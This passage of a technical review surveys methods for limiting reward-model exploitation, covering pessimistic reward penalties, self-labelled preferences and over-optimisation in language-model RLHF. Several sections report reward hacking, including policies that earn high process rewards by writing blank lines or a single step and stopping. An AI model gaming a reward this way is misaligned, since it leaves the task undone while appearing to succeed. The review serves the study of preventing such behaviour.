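Hu and colleagues tested the methods with 50,000 annotated and 100,000 unlabelled steps, using IQL instead of CQL. Walker2d is a simulated two-legged robot. The table gives average scores over five runs.

| Robot | Annotated data | Unlabelled data | Zero labels | Plain prediction | PDS | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | medium | medium | 58.7 | 64.8 | 73.9 | 66.3 |
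| Hopper | expert | random | 53.3 | 27.9 | 42.7 | 18.1 |
| Hopper | random | expert | 4.3 | 84.7 | 92.3 | 40.1 |
| Walker2d | medium | medium | 70.8 | 71.4 | 76.1 | 74.6 |
| Walker2d | expert | random | 25.7 | 2.7 | 39.5 | 22.6 |
| Walker2d | random | expert | 0.4 | 95.3 | 101.4 | 15.8 |

PDS beat plain prediction in all six rows and beat zero labels in five. Zero labels did relatively well when the unlabelled data were poor, and plain prediction did well when the data were good. On a version of the door and drawer tasks, PDS averaged 119.1, plain prediction 105.5 and zero labels 57.2, whereas Yu and colleagues had ranked zero labels above plain prediction.

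The two papers differ most on Hopper with random annotated data and expert unlabelled data, where zero labels scored 4.3 for Hu and colleagues and up to 97.0 for Yu and colleagues. The papers used different offline algorithms, but their different proportions of unlabelled data could explain much of the gap. Hu and colleagues had two unlabelled steps for every annotated one. Yu and colleagues scored 10.0 with equal amounts, 81.8 with ten times as many unlabelled steps and 97.0 with a hundred times as many.

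Hu and colleagues' scores are a poor measure of exploitation, though. In the last row, plain prediction scored 95.3 and the true reward 15.8, so something other than reward accuracy must have affected the result. The size of PDS's benefit is also uncertain. For Walker2d with expert annotated data and random unlabelled data, an appendix gives PDS a score of 77.6 instead of 39.5. In the same appendix, plain prediction scored 39.6 when the team stopped training the reward model early. Averaging ten models without a penalty scored only 18.9, which suggests that the penalty improves on averaging alone.

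The rule for setting k weakens the penalty when the reward model overrates much of the unlabelled data. In their experiments, Hu and colleagues subtracted kσ from the lowest of the ten predictions instead of the mean, and set k in proportion to how far the average predicted reward on unlabelled data fell below the average on annotated data. Overrating the unlabelled data narrows that gap, which lowers k. If the unlabelled average is higher than the annotated one, k is 0 and the only remaining protection is the use of the lowest prediction.

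### Rewards for fewer than 1% of steps

Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease with electrical pulses from implanted electrodes. In *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) wanted to use recorded data to learn when to adjust the pulses. A device measured neural signals every second but scored the patient's slowness of movement only every 120 seconds, so about 0.8% of the steps had a reward.

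Their method lowers the reward estimates but not the critic's estimates of future reward, which makes it simpler than PDS. This requires the annotated data to cover what the best policy does and the combined data to cover what any policy might do. The second condition becomes easier to meet as varied unlabelled data accumulate, but a robot's recordings would rarely meet it fully.

Zhu and colleagues also use unlabelled data to estimate the reward itself. They first train a flexible model, a random forest, on the annotated steps. They fit a simple formula to its predictions on the unlabelled steps, fit a second one to its errors on the annotated steps, and add the two. If the flexible model predicts well, its errors vary less than the rewards do, so the combined estimate has a smaller standard error Δ than a formula fitted to the annotations alone. The policy receives

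r̃ = r̂ − zΔ,

where r̂ is the combined estimate and z is about 2 for a 95% confidence interval. The correction is unbiased if the annotated and unlabelled steps come from the same distribution, as is plausible when a device takes a score at fixed intervals. It is less reliable if the annotations come from experts and the unlabelled steps from random movement, because the best simple formula may differ between the two.

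The bound applies to each reward separately, and each bound has a chance α of being too high. If α is 5%, about 50 of 1,000 state-action pairs may have rewards that are too high, and training favours those pairs. In Zhu and colleagues' guarantee, these errors can reduce the return by up to 2αR/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest reward. At γ = 0.99, keeping that loss to 1% of the largest possible return requires an α of 0.00005, which raises z from about 2 to about 4.

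The method reportedly earned a higher cumulative reward in the brain-stimulation study. In a small grid world, it clearly beat training on plain predictions when the annotated data came mostly from a near-optimal policy. The advantage shrank as the annotated behaviour became more random and covered more of the grid.

### Whether caution removes exploitation

If the lowered reward never exceeds the true reward, a policy's predicted return is a lower bound on its true return. Zero labels meet this condition whenever true rewards are non-negative, and PDS meets it with high probability in a linear MDP. As long as the critic's estimates are sound, the bound rules out the typical form of exploitation, in which a policy has a high predicted return but fails at the task.

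The penalty doesn't make the two rewards rank policies in the same order. In the example, the penalised reward at k = 2 ranks the usual grasp above the better side grasp, so the pair is still hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition. The loss comes from avoiding good behaviour, which is usually less dangerous than pursuing bad behaviour but can still leave a task undone.

With neural networks, nobody can guarantee that the penalised reward is a lower bound on the true reward. In practice, penalties mainly keep the policy where the reward models agree, and the policy can still exploit their errors there.

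More annotations can correct both kinds of error. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, build on PDS to choose which recorded steps to annotate. They show that the reward error that matters is the uncertainty in states the best policy visits. If every step belongs to a separate kind and ν is 1, annotating a kind that already has n annotations reduces their measure of uncertainty by

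m/((n + 1)(n + 2)),

where m is how often the best policy visits that kind. One annotation for a kind with none that makes up 1% of the best policy's steps is worth about 100 times as much as one more for a kind with 99 that makes up half of them.

Because the best policy is unknown, Zhang and colleagues' method, SURE, looks for uncertain states from which the agent can reach states it currently estimates to be good. It updates the reward model and policy after each annotation. They report that a few reward labels gave nearly the same performance as full annotation across several tasks and offline algorithms. For the robot arm, annotating the side grasp once could reveal its value without weakening the penalty on everything else.

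## Labelling unannotated comparisons with the reward model's own confident guesses

Pessimistic methods lower a reward model's uncertain predictions, whereas self-labelling methods discard them and train the model on its confident predictions as pseudo-labels. *SURF* (Park, Seo et al., 2022) applied this to preferences between clips of behaviour. An agent's replay buffer contains far more pairs of clips than anyone could compare, but the reward model can guess which clip in each pair is better.

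### The confidence threshold

For an unannotated pair of clips, the Bradley-Terry formula converts their predicted returns into the probability that each clip is preferred. The pseudo-label marks the clip with the higher probability as preferred. Park and colleagues use the label only if that probability exceeds a threshold τ, which they set to 0.99 or 0.999 depending on the task.

Suppose τ = 0.99 and the reward model predicts returns of 6 and 1 for a pair. Its probability of preferring the first is 1/(1 + e⁻⁵), or 0.993, so the pair is kept. If the predicted returns are 3 and 1, the probability is 0.88 and the pair is dropped. The reward model relabels the sampled pairs at every training step, so whether a pair is kept can change during training.

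The reward model minimises

L = average of ℓ(annotated pairs, human labels) + λ × average of 1[c > τ] × ℓ(unannotated pairs, pseudo-labels),

where ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, c is the probability of the preferred clip, and 1[c > τ] is 1 if the pair passes the threshold and 0 otherwise. Park and colleagues set λ to 1 and drew four unannotated pairs for every annotated one, since many would fail the threshold.

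A threshold of 0.99 is less strict than it sounds, because it requires only that one predicted return exceed the other by 4.6. The clips last 60 steps, and the predicted reward at each step lies between −1 and 1, so an average difference of 0.077 per step, less than 4% of that range, is enough. The probability depends only on the difference between the predicted returns, so a comparison can meet the threshold even when little evidence supports those predictions.

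### Cropping the clips

Park and colleagues also crop the clips in both annotated and unannotated pairs. They choose a random length between 45 and 55 steps and cut a piece of that length from each clip, starting at a separate random point in each. The two pieces must be equally long because the formula compares total rewards. They keep the pair's label, assuming that a small shift or cut wouldn't change a person's preference. Pseudo-labels come from the full clips, so this step trains the reward model to give the same preference for the pieces as for the full clips.

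The assumption can fail when a brief event decides the preference. If a robot finishes opening a window in the last 5 of 60 steps, about half of the random crops leave out all five of those steps. Cropping probably suits walking better, because any few seconds of walking look much like the rest.

### Results with a simulated annotator

SURF builds on PEBBLE, a 2021 method that trains a policy on a reward model learned from preferences. Park and colleagues compared the two methods with the same number of annotations, and also trained agents on the true reward. The annotator was a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true return, so it made no mistakes.

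The experiments used six robot-arm tasks, with budgets of 400 to 10,000 comparisons, and three walking and running tasks, with budgets of 100 or 1,000. The annotations arrived in small batches during training. In the window-opening task, for example, the program compared 10 pairs every 5,000 steps, so a budget of 400 comparisons lasted about 200,000 steps.

SURF outperformed PEBBLE in all nine tasks and matched training on the true reward in four of the six arm tasks. It needed 400 comparisons to reach that level in window opening, while the published figure for PEBBLE is 2,500. SURF also worked from camera images in a walking task with 200 comparisons, whereas learning from unlabelled Atari frames had not helped Ibarz and colleagues. Park and colleagues report these results as learning curves averaged over five runs.

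In the walking task with 100 comparisons, pseudo-labels alone made PEBBLE learn faster and reach a higher final score. Cropping improved PEBBLE both with and without pseudo-labels, and combining the two worked best. The pattern was similar in window opening with 400 comparisons and hammering with 10,000. The advantage of combining them was largest with 50 or 100 comparisons.

Cropping the clips helped more than multiplying the states by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2, and adding random noise made results worse. Confidence thresholds from 0.97 to 0.999 gave similar results, while 0.95 did worse. Performance also dipped when each batch held seven unannotated pairs per annotated one, which Park and colleagues attribute to overfitting the unannotated data.

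### How a confident mistake becomes entrenched

A confidence threshold removes uncertain guesses but keeps confident mistakes. Suppose the reward model overrates states in which the gripper rests against the window, so it predicts a return of 6 for a clip of the gripper resting there and 1 for a clip of the window slowly opening. A person would prefer the second clip, but the pair passes the 0.99 threshold with the wrong label. Training on that label widens the gap between the two returns, and once the gap reaches 7, the pair passes even a threshold of 0.999.

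The error can spread because the network uses the same parameters for similar states. The policy then has a stronger incentive to rest the gripper against the window, and the buffer fills with clips of it doing so. These clips supply more pairs for the reward model to mislabel.

A human comparison can quickly reverse this. If P is the probability that the model gives to the wrong clip, a wrong pseudo-label widens the gap with strength 1 − P, while a correct annotation of the same pair narrows it with strength P. At a gap of 5, these strengths are 0.007 and 0.993, so the annotation's push is about 150 times as strong. Once P falls below 0.99, the wrong pseudo-label also drops out of the loss. Without the annotation, many small pushes can accumulate. Park and colleagues use the Adam optimiser, which scales updates by the size of recent gradients, so once the network fits the human labels, weak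 gradients can still change it.

Continued annotation therefore helps only if the annotator sees the right pairs. Like Christiano and colleagues, Park and colleagues requested labels for pairs on which their three reward models disagreed. A mistake that all three make confidently causes little disagreement, so the annotator is unlikely to see it, yet it easily passes the threshold for pseudo-labels. Labelling random pairs, as Ibarz and colleagues did, would reveal the mistake once the policy exploited it often. Mixing some random pairs into the requests would guard against such mistakes while using few labels.

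Park and colleagues did not test for entrenchment. They never measured how many pseudo-labels were wrong, and new, error-free annotations kept arriving while the agent learned. The rise in true return shows that the pseudo-labels did more good than harm in these tasks, but not what would happen if annotation stopped and self-labelling continued.

### Ten comparisons and no further annotation

Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to that test. They ran SURF offline with ten fixed comparisons per task and trained the policies with IQL. The table shows scores averaged over five runs; for the arm tasks, the score is the success rate in per cent. "Medium-replay" data come from the training history of a partly trained policy, and "medium-expert" data mix partly trained and expert behaviour.

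| Data | Ten comparisons only | SURF | Luu and colleagues' method (VOTP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 36.5 | 9.3 | 91.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 89.1 | 65.5 | 105.7 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 32.4 | 64.9 | 66.3 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 103.4 | 103.2 | 108.1 |
| Four arm tasks, average | 31.0 | 51.0 | 67.6 |

Self-labelling lowered the score on both Hopper datasets but helped on one Walker2d dataset and in the arm tasks. Luu and colleagues suggest that confirmation bias lowered the Hopper scores, meaning that the model trained on its own mistakes and became more confident in them. This explanation is plausible but unmeasured, because they don't report the accuracy of SURF's labels. The extra pairs were probably not at fault. When Luu and colleagues supplied reference labels for extra pairs, the average score over the four Hopper and Walker2d datasets was 92.4, compared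 with 65.3 for ten comparisons alone and 59.5 for SURF.

VOTP derives its pseudo-labels from annotated comparisons rather than from the reward model's guesses. A network already trained on videos of everyday human activities converts each clip into a list of numbers. An algorithm called optimal transport then matches unlabelled clips to annotated ones so that the total distance between their lists is as small as possible, and the preferences carry over in proportion to the strength of each match.

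Suppose a person preferred clip G to clip H. Unlabelled clip A matches G with weight 0.4 and H with weight 0.1, while clip B matches G with weight 0.1 and H with weight 0.4. The score in favour of A is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15. The maximum is 0.25, so the normalised score is 0.6, above the thresholds of 0.15 to 0.45 that Luu and colleagues used. A reward model's early mistakes cannot influence these labels, although the video network can make errors of its own.

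Luu and colleagues also trained a real robot arm to lift a banana, using 5 human comparisons and 2,000 unlabelled pairs. The policy succeeded in 8 of 10 trials with VOTP and in 5 of 10 with the human comparisons alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In one failed attempt, the reward model trained on human comparisons alone gave high rewards to the failed behaviour, while the model trained with VOTP did not. A reward model trained on so few human comparisons can therefore start with the kind of error that self-labelling would reinforce.

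### Measured errors in pseudo-labels

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) measured what confidence filters remove in *LEASE*. They trained three reward models on 100 comparisons and used a learned model of the environment to generate new clips. Their filter keeps a pair if the three models' average confidence is high and their predictions vary little. The table shows the average accuracy of the pseudo-labels in three simulated robot-hand tasks: handling a pen, opening a door and hammering.

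| Filter | Correct pseudo-labels |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4% |
| Low variation between models only | 85.1% |
| High confidence only | 86.0% |
| Both | 87.4% |

The full filter reduced the error rate only from 14.6% to 12.6%. Liu and colleagues describe larger improvements in their text than their table supports. They set the confidence threshold for these tasks at 0.95, so fewer than 5% of the kept labels would be wrong if the models' confidence were accurate, but the actual rate was more than twice that. This is direct evidence that confident mistakes are common when annotations are scarce, although SURF uses higher thresholds and keeps receiving new annotations.

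An error rate of 12.6% may be high enough to matter. According to *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025), earlier work found that Bradley-Terry reward models deteriorate once more than 10% of labels are wrong. Liu and colleagues' theory also shows why more unlabelled data cannot solve the problem. Let ε be the share of wrong pseudo-labels, Ω the largest possible loss on a pair and N the total number of pairs. Their upper bound on the reward model's expected loss includes

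εΩ + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2N)),

where δ is the chance that the bound fails. With δ = 0.05, increasing N from 100 to 10,000 shrinks the second term from 0.41 to 0.04. If ε is 0.126 and Ω is 5, the first term stays at 0.63 however many pairs the designers add. The bound describes a worst case, so real losses may be much smaller.

*Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (2024) warns that a model trained on all its own labels would perform no better than before. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a reward model trained without the filter did worse than one trained on the 100 comparisons alone. Its predictions fell into a narrow range and tracked the true reward less well.

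Filtering gave modest gains in policy performance. On six walking and running datasets with human comparisons, Liu and colleagues' method raised the average score from 59.4 to 64.4 with the offline algorithm CQL, about the same as with 2,000 comparisons. With IQL the score rose only from 65.2 to 66.4, while 2,000 comparisons gave 77.9.

Some methods for language models try to keep early mistakes from persisting. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) gives human labels more weight early in training, when pseudo-labels are least reliable. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) converts scores into confidence using only human comparisons and restarts the reward model from random parameters before each new round. Restarting erases mistakes stored in the parameters, but the new model still trains on the previous model's pseudo-labels and can learn the mistakes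 again.

### Replacing zero rewards in sparse tasks

Li, Huang and Sun (2025), in *Shaping Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, use confident guesses where the agent does observe its reward but nearly always receives zero. They treat the zero-reward steps as unlabelled and the rest as labelled. They then replace some of the zeros with rewards that the agent has already received elsewhere, so that the agent gets more frequent guidance.

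Two networks estimate the probability that a step matches each earlier reward. One uses the current state and action, the other uses the next state, and the method averages their probabilities. Suppose the agent has previously earned rewards of 100 and 300. If the networks assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 to the reward of 100, the average is 0.85. With a threshold of 0.8, the step receives 100 instead of 0. If no reward passes the threshold, the step keeps its reward of 0.

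The networks and the policy train in alternation. The networks minimise

L = L_QV + βL_s + (1 − β)L_r.

L_r measures errors on steps with non-zero rewards. L_s applies to the zero-reward steps and compares the predictions for two altered copies of each state, one with slight noise and one with heavier changes. If both predictions pass the threshold, the prediction for the slightly altered copy becomes the label for the heavily altered one. Li, Huang and Sun introduce "entropy augmentation" for the heavier changes. It divides the recorded state variables into blocks and multiplies each block by its Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly its values are spread. L_QV penalises the state-action network when its estimate falls below the state network's.

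The zero rewards in this setting are correct, not missing, so replacing any of them changes the task. The agent may then gain more by lingering near a goal than by reaching it, as with badly timed rewards in the earlier Atari experiments. Li, Huang and Sun's method assigns whole rewards to individual steps, so unlike policy-invariant shaping, it can change which policy is optimal.

The experiments covered five Atari games, with the console's 128 bytes of memory as input instead of images, and a simulated arm that must reach a target. The method outperformed RCP, a supervised method, in all five games. In Montezuma's Revenge its best score was nearly twice RCP's, but in a separate test the best scores averaged 167 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 104. Entropy augmentation raised the best score by 15.8% compared with other alterations. Adding L_QV improved the average best score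 in three of four games but lowered it from 262.5 to 200 in Venture. Thresholds between 0.8 and 0.9 worked best.

The arm also did better than with SORS, another reward-shaping method. However, the arm's reward is −1 until it reaches the target and 0 afterwards, so the rule for choosing unlabelled steps, taken literally, would select the successful ones.

These results are weak evidence about whether policies exploited the reward model's errors. For three of the games and the arm task, the plots show the best score reached so far, which can never fall. If a policy learned to collect rewards that the model gave in error and stopped performing well, its curve would go flat.

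## Language-model reward models trained on unlabelled responses

Unlabelled experience is even easier to collect for language models than for robots. The state is a prompt, such as a user's question, and the action is the model's response. A language model can write any number of responses automatically, but a person has to read two of them to say which is better. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns from these comparisons to score whole responses, and the language model, which is the policy, trains on those scores.

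The unlabelled responses can come from a fixed collection or from the policy during training. A fixed collection can make the reward model more accurate on similar responses. The policy's responses matter more for exploitation, because they shift during training towards those the reward model overrates.

### A penalty for leaving the starting model

The first annotations usually compare responses that the language model wrote before reinforcement learning, so the reward model is most reliable on responses like those. Developers therefore penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write the resulting reward as

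R(x, y) = r̂(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy in training, π₀ the starting model and β the strength of the penalty. If training has made a response 20 times as likely, the logarithm is about 3. With β = 0.1, the response then loses 0.3 of its reward. The average of this logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. It is zero at the start of training, and its unit is the nat.

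The penalty is a crude form of pessimism. It doesn't require an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty, but it penalizes a good new kind of response as much as an exploit whose probability has risen by the same factor. It also gives little protection against overrated responses that the starting model already produces often. These responses resemble the wrong-drawer failures in *CriticHack*.

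### Measuring over-optimisation

Tracking the true reward during training would require people to judge responses at many points, which is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised responses against the smaller models and tracked the scores from both the smaller models and the large one.

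The two optimisation methods were reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, an unchanged language model generates n responses to a prompt, and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. The KL divergence from the starting model is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

With both methods, the predicted reward kept rising while the true reward rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. The change in true reward closely followed

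R(d) = d(a − bd) for best-of-n sampling and
R(d) = d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b depend on the reward model and the method. For example, if a is 0.8 and b is 0.2, best-of-n sampling improves the true reward by 0.6 at d = 1 and by 0.8 at d = 2. The improvement is back to 0.6 at d = 3 and gone at d = 4. In general, the best-of-n curve returns to its starting level at four times the divergence of its peak, and the reinforcement-learning curve at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

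They link a to ordinary random error. They attribute the fall in true reward, and therefore most of b, to responses unlike those in the annotated data. The earlier worked example with 1,000 behaviours had the same two kinds of error.

Larger reward models had a smaller b, and more comparisons also reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons didn't help. A larger policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

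Gao and colleagues found that the penalty on divergence made the true reward level off sooner but did not change the true reward at any given divergence. Stopping training early would have had the same effect. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Direct alignment algorithms train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model, but they still over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for the true reward and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these algorithms. Correcting for response length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

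All these curves measure the gap between an optimised model and a stand-in for human judgement. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment does not cover a second gap, between the labels and what people really want.

### How far a given number of comparisons can go

Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model. Each possible response has an independent true reward, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K nats, no method can improve the average true reward by more than

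σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The second term in the minimum arises because the annotations cover a limited number of responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a prompt. The highest of that many normal draws lies roughly √(2 log(2pM)) standard deviations above the average. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so its expected reward is the average.

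By this reasoning, the useful amount of divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If every response is relevant, increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to 1,000,000 roughly doubles the useful divergence and raises the achievable improvement by about 40%.

The bound holds however a method uses the comparisons, even if it uses them to make pseudo-labels. Unlabelled responses do not help in this model, because one response's reward gives no information about another's. In practice, any benefit from them has to come from the similarities between real responses and from the large amount of information a language model already contains about what makes an answer good.

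Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They trained smaller models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest true reward that best-of-n sampling reached with each. For the smallest model, a curve proportional to √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Slow growth is well supported, but its exact form is less certain because a curve in log M explained 99.0% and fitted slightly better than √log M when the labels were noisy.

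They added comparisons by increasing the number of prompts from 2 to 1,000, so the improvement reflects more variety as well as more data. They also only selected or reweighted responses from the starting model, whereas a policy trained by reinforcement learning can move much further from the annotated data.

### Refitting the reward model to the policy's responses

Annotating the policy's new responses should reduce the errors behind b, as continued annotation did in Atari. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If a policy covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final true reward should rise by

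bd log k.

Going from one stage to two adds 0.69bd, and so does going from two to four, so each later stage adds less. The prediction assumes that a and b stay the same in every stage.

Wolf and colleagues refitted the reward model over four rounds. In each round, the current policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled the pairs in place of people. A new 70-million-parameter reward model learned from these labels, and a 410-million-parameter language model then trained on its predictions. Most results combine eight runs.

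In the first round, the true reward fell below zero once the divergence passed about 200 nats. The penalty hardly restrained the policy, because with β at 0.0001, a divergence of 200 nats reduced the reward by only 0.02. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original model kept a positive true reward even at high divergence.

The best reward models learned from the comparisons of all rounds. Part of their advantage came from having more data, since the fourth model had 4,000 comparisons and the first had 1,000. But a reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 also led to much better results than the first, so comparisons of the policy's current behaviour helped more than the same number from the starting model. Averaging the reward models of all rounds was no better than using the newest one, although averaging worked better with reward models of 160 million parameters.

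A better reward model did not always repair an over-optimised policy. When each round continued from the previous policy, over-optimisation in the second round kept the average true reward at or below zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's responses, which leaves few differences for reinforcement learning to use. Starting each round from a mixture of the old and new policies worked better but did not recover the worst runs. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable. In Atari, by contrast, scores dropped only temporarily during joint training.

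Improvements shrank after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' expectation of diminishing returns but doesn't test their formula, because the most successful policies were retrained from the starting point each round instead of moving further from it in stages.

Wolf and colleagues' method needs new labels in every round. A team could instead generate preferences between the policy's responses automatically and refit the reward model to them. But if the old reward model supplies these preferences, refitting can entrench its confident mistakes, the risk described earlier for SURF. The preferences need to draw on other information, such as a different model or a signal the policy has not optimised.

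### Self-training on confident comparisons

*Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* pseudo-labels a fixed collection of response pairs. Its main reward models are language models that read a prompt with two responses, A and B, and output the probability that each is better. The responses appear in random order because language models tend to favour a particular position. As in SURF, the model learns from the human comparisons, labels the unlabelled pairs and keeps only its confident predictions, here those with a probability of at least 0.8. It then trains on both sets of labels together and repeats the labelling.

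The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench, a test with 2,985 comparisons, before and after three rounds of self-training. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Reward model | Human comparisons used | Before | After | With human labels for all the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 175,000 | 52.4% | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 43,750 | 68.8% | 84.2% | 86.2% |
| PairRM | none | 58.0% | 70.1% | not reported |

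PairRM, which has 0.4 billion parameters, needed no new human comparisons because its developers had already trained it as a reward model. The other two got most of the benefit of labelling everything. Even so, 43,750 comparisons is far more than the few hundred used in many robot experiments.

PairRM and Gemma did poorly in one of the test's four categories, "chat hard", which the averages don't show. According to the paper, simpler responses tend to be correct in that category, whereas longer ones tend to be correct in ordinary chat. PairRM's accuracy on "chat hard" fell from 53.3% to 43.0% during self-training. Gemma's had already fallen from 50.0% to 36.0% after training on human comparisons, and self-training left it at 35.7%. Llama3's rose from 40.8% to 59.2%.

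An accuracy well below 50% means that the model systematically favours the wrong kind of response. If the model favours longer responses, a policy could raise its score just by writing more. PairRM's average accuracy on RewardBench rose while a bias of this sort grew stronger, so the rise is not evidence that a policy would exploit PairRM less.

### Agreement across training rounds

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, build pseudo-labels from agreement instead of a confidence threshold. Their reward model writes a critique of two responses and then names the better one. For each pair it does this eight times. A verdict for the first response counts as −1 and a verdict for the second as +1. The pseudo-label is

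ŷ = sign(average of the current verdicts + average of the pair's earlier pseudo-labels).

Suppose five of the eight verdicts favour the first response and three favour the second, so the current average is −0.25. If the pair's earlier labels were +1, +1 and −1, their average is 0.33. The sum is 0.08, so the new label is +1, even though most of the current verdicts favour the first response. If the sum is exactly zero, the pair gives no reward.

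The reward model then trains by reinforcement learning on its own verdicts. The reward is 1 for a verdict that matches the pseudo-label and −1 for one that contradicts it. A matching verdict receives another 0.1 if its critique is among those most similar to the other critiques of the same pair. Output in the wrong format receives −5.

Liang and colleagues measured average accuracy on five sets of comparisons.

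| Training of the reward model | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 70.9% |
| Majority vote of current verdicts | 69.5% | 71.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on human labels | 69.8% | 72.5% |
| ConsistRM | 71.0% | 73.5% |

The earlier labels were the most important part. Without them, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 70.4%, slightly less than it scored with no training. The share of correct pseudo-labels rose from 80% to 91.5% over 320 training steps.

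This stability can also preserve wrong labels. If a pair has been mislabelled in every earlier round, even eight correct verdicts in the current round only bring the sum to zero, so the label cannot change until a later round. Wrong labels did little harm to accuracy in these experiments, since removing them and retraining changed the average from 73.5% to 73.3%.

The method also depends more on human labels than Liang and colleagues claim. Before training, they removed every pair on which all eight verdicts matched the human label. This made the remaining data harder, so it did not inflate the accuracy of the pseudo-labels. But a team without human labels could not apply this filter, because it could not tell unanimous correct verdicts from unanimous wrong ones.

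ConsistRM improved accuracy, but Liang and colleagues did not train a policy on it, so they did not test whether it reduces exploitation. They did see possible exploitation while training the reward model itself. When they replaced the reward for similar critiques with one for high confidence in individual words, average accuracy on two of the tests fell from 68.2% to about 65.4%. They suggest that the model had learned to produce confident errors.

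### Scoring reasoning steps without labels

In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained policies on both a supervised and an unsupervised reward model. A process reward model scores every step of a worked solution instead of only the whole response. Human labels for these models are especially expensive because someone has to check each line of reasoning.

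Their unsupervised method uses a general language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, as the source of the training signal. To judge whether step j is the first wrong step in a solution, they insert a plus sign after each earlier step and a minus sign after step j. They then add the logarithms of the probabilities that the language model gives to those signs:

S(j) = log p⁻(j) + log p⁺(1) + … + log p⁺(j − 1).

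Suppose a solution has three steps, and the language model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.5 to a plus sign after steps 1, 2 and 3. The first error is most likely to be at step 2, with a probability of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The probability of no error is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.135.

Gadetsky and colleagues use a language model to score about 13 solutions together in one long text, so that the marked solutions at the beginning serve as examples for the later ones. The process reward model is an adapted copy of the same language model, which they train by reinforcement learning to choose error positions with a high joint score.

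This score could be exploited too, because it could become very high when every solution in the text had the same label, such as "no error", regardless of where the real errors were. Gadetsky and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty when more than about three quarters of the labels fall at the two extremes, "first step wrong" and "no error". They also reward the model for varying its predictions.

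The solutions came from PRM800K, a dataset with human labels for each step. The unsupervised model did not use these labels. For comparison, the team trained a supervised model with the same architecture on the same solutions and their labels.

The unsupervised model was better at finding the first error in a solution than the general language model was when scoring each solution separately. On four sets of mathematics problems, its F1 score, which combines accuracy on flawed and correct solutions, was 8 to 13 points higher. The supervised and unsupervised models were almost equally good at picking the best of eight solutions, with average accuracies of 60.0% and 60.1%.

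### Different collapses from similarly accurate models

The two models behaved very differently when used as training rewards. Gadetsky and colleagues trained three language models on mathematics problems for up to 532 iterations, with three runs for each combination. The table shows the results when the process reward was the only reward.

| Policy | Supervised reward model | Unsupervised reward model |
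|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Collapse in fewer than 50 iterations | No collapse |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Collapse after several hundred iterations | No collapse |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Collapse at about iteration 30 | Collapse at about iteration 100 |

With the supervised model, the policies collapsed to writing empty or extremely short responses, such as a couple of blank lines, which earned a reward of about 0.65. The reward jumped when this happened, so genuine attempts had evidently been earning less. In one run, the policy later began continuing the prompt's wording, again without solving anything.

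Trained with the unsupervised reward model, Qwen2.5-7B learned to write one sensible step and stop. When asked for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, it wrote only that either 2n − 7 = 3 or 2n − 7 = −3. This correct step earned a reward of 0.99, although the response never gave the answer, 7.

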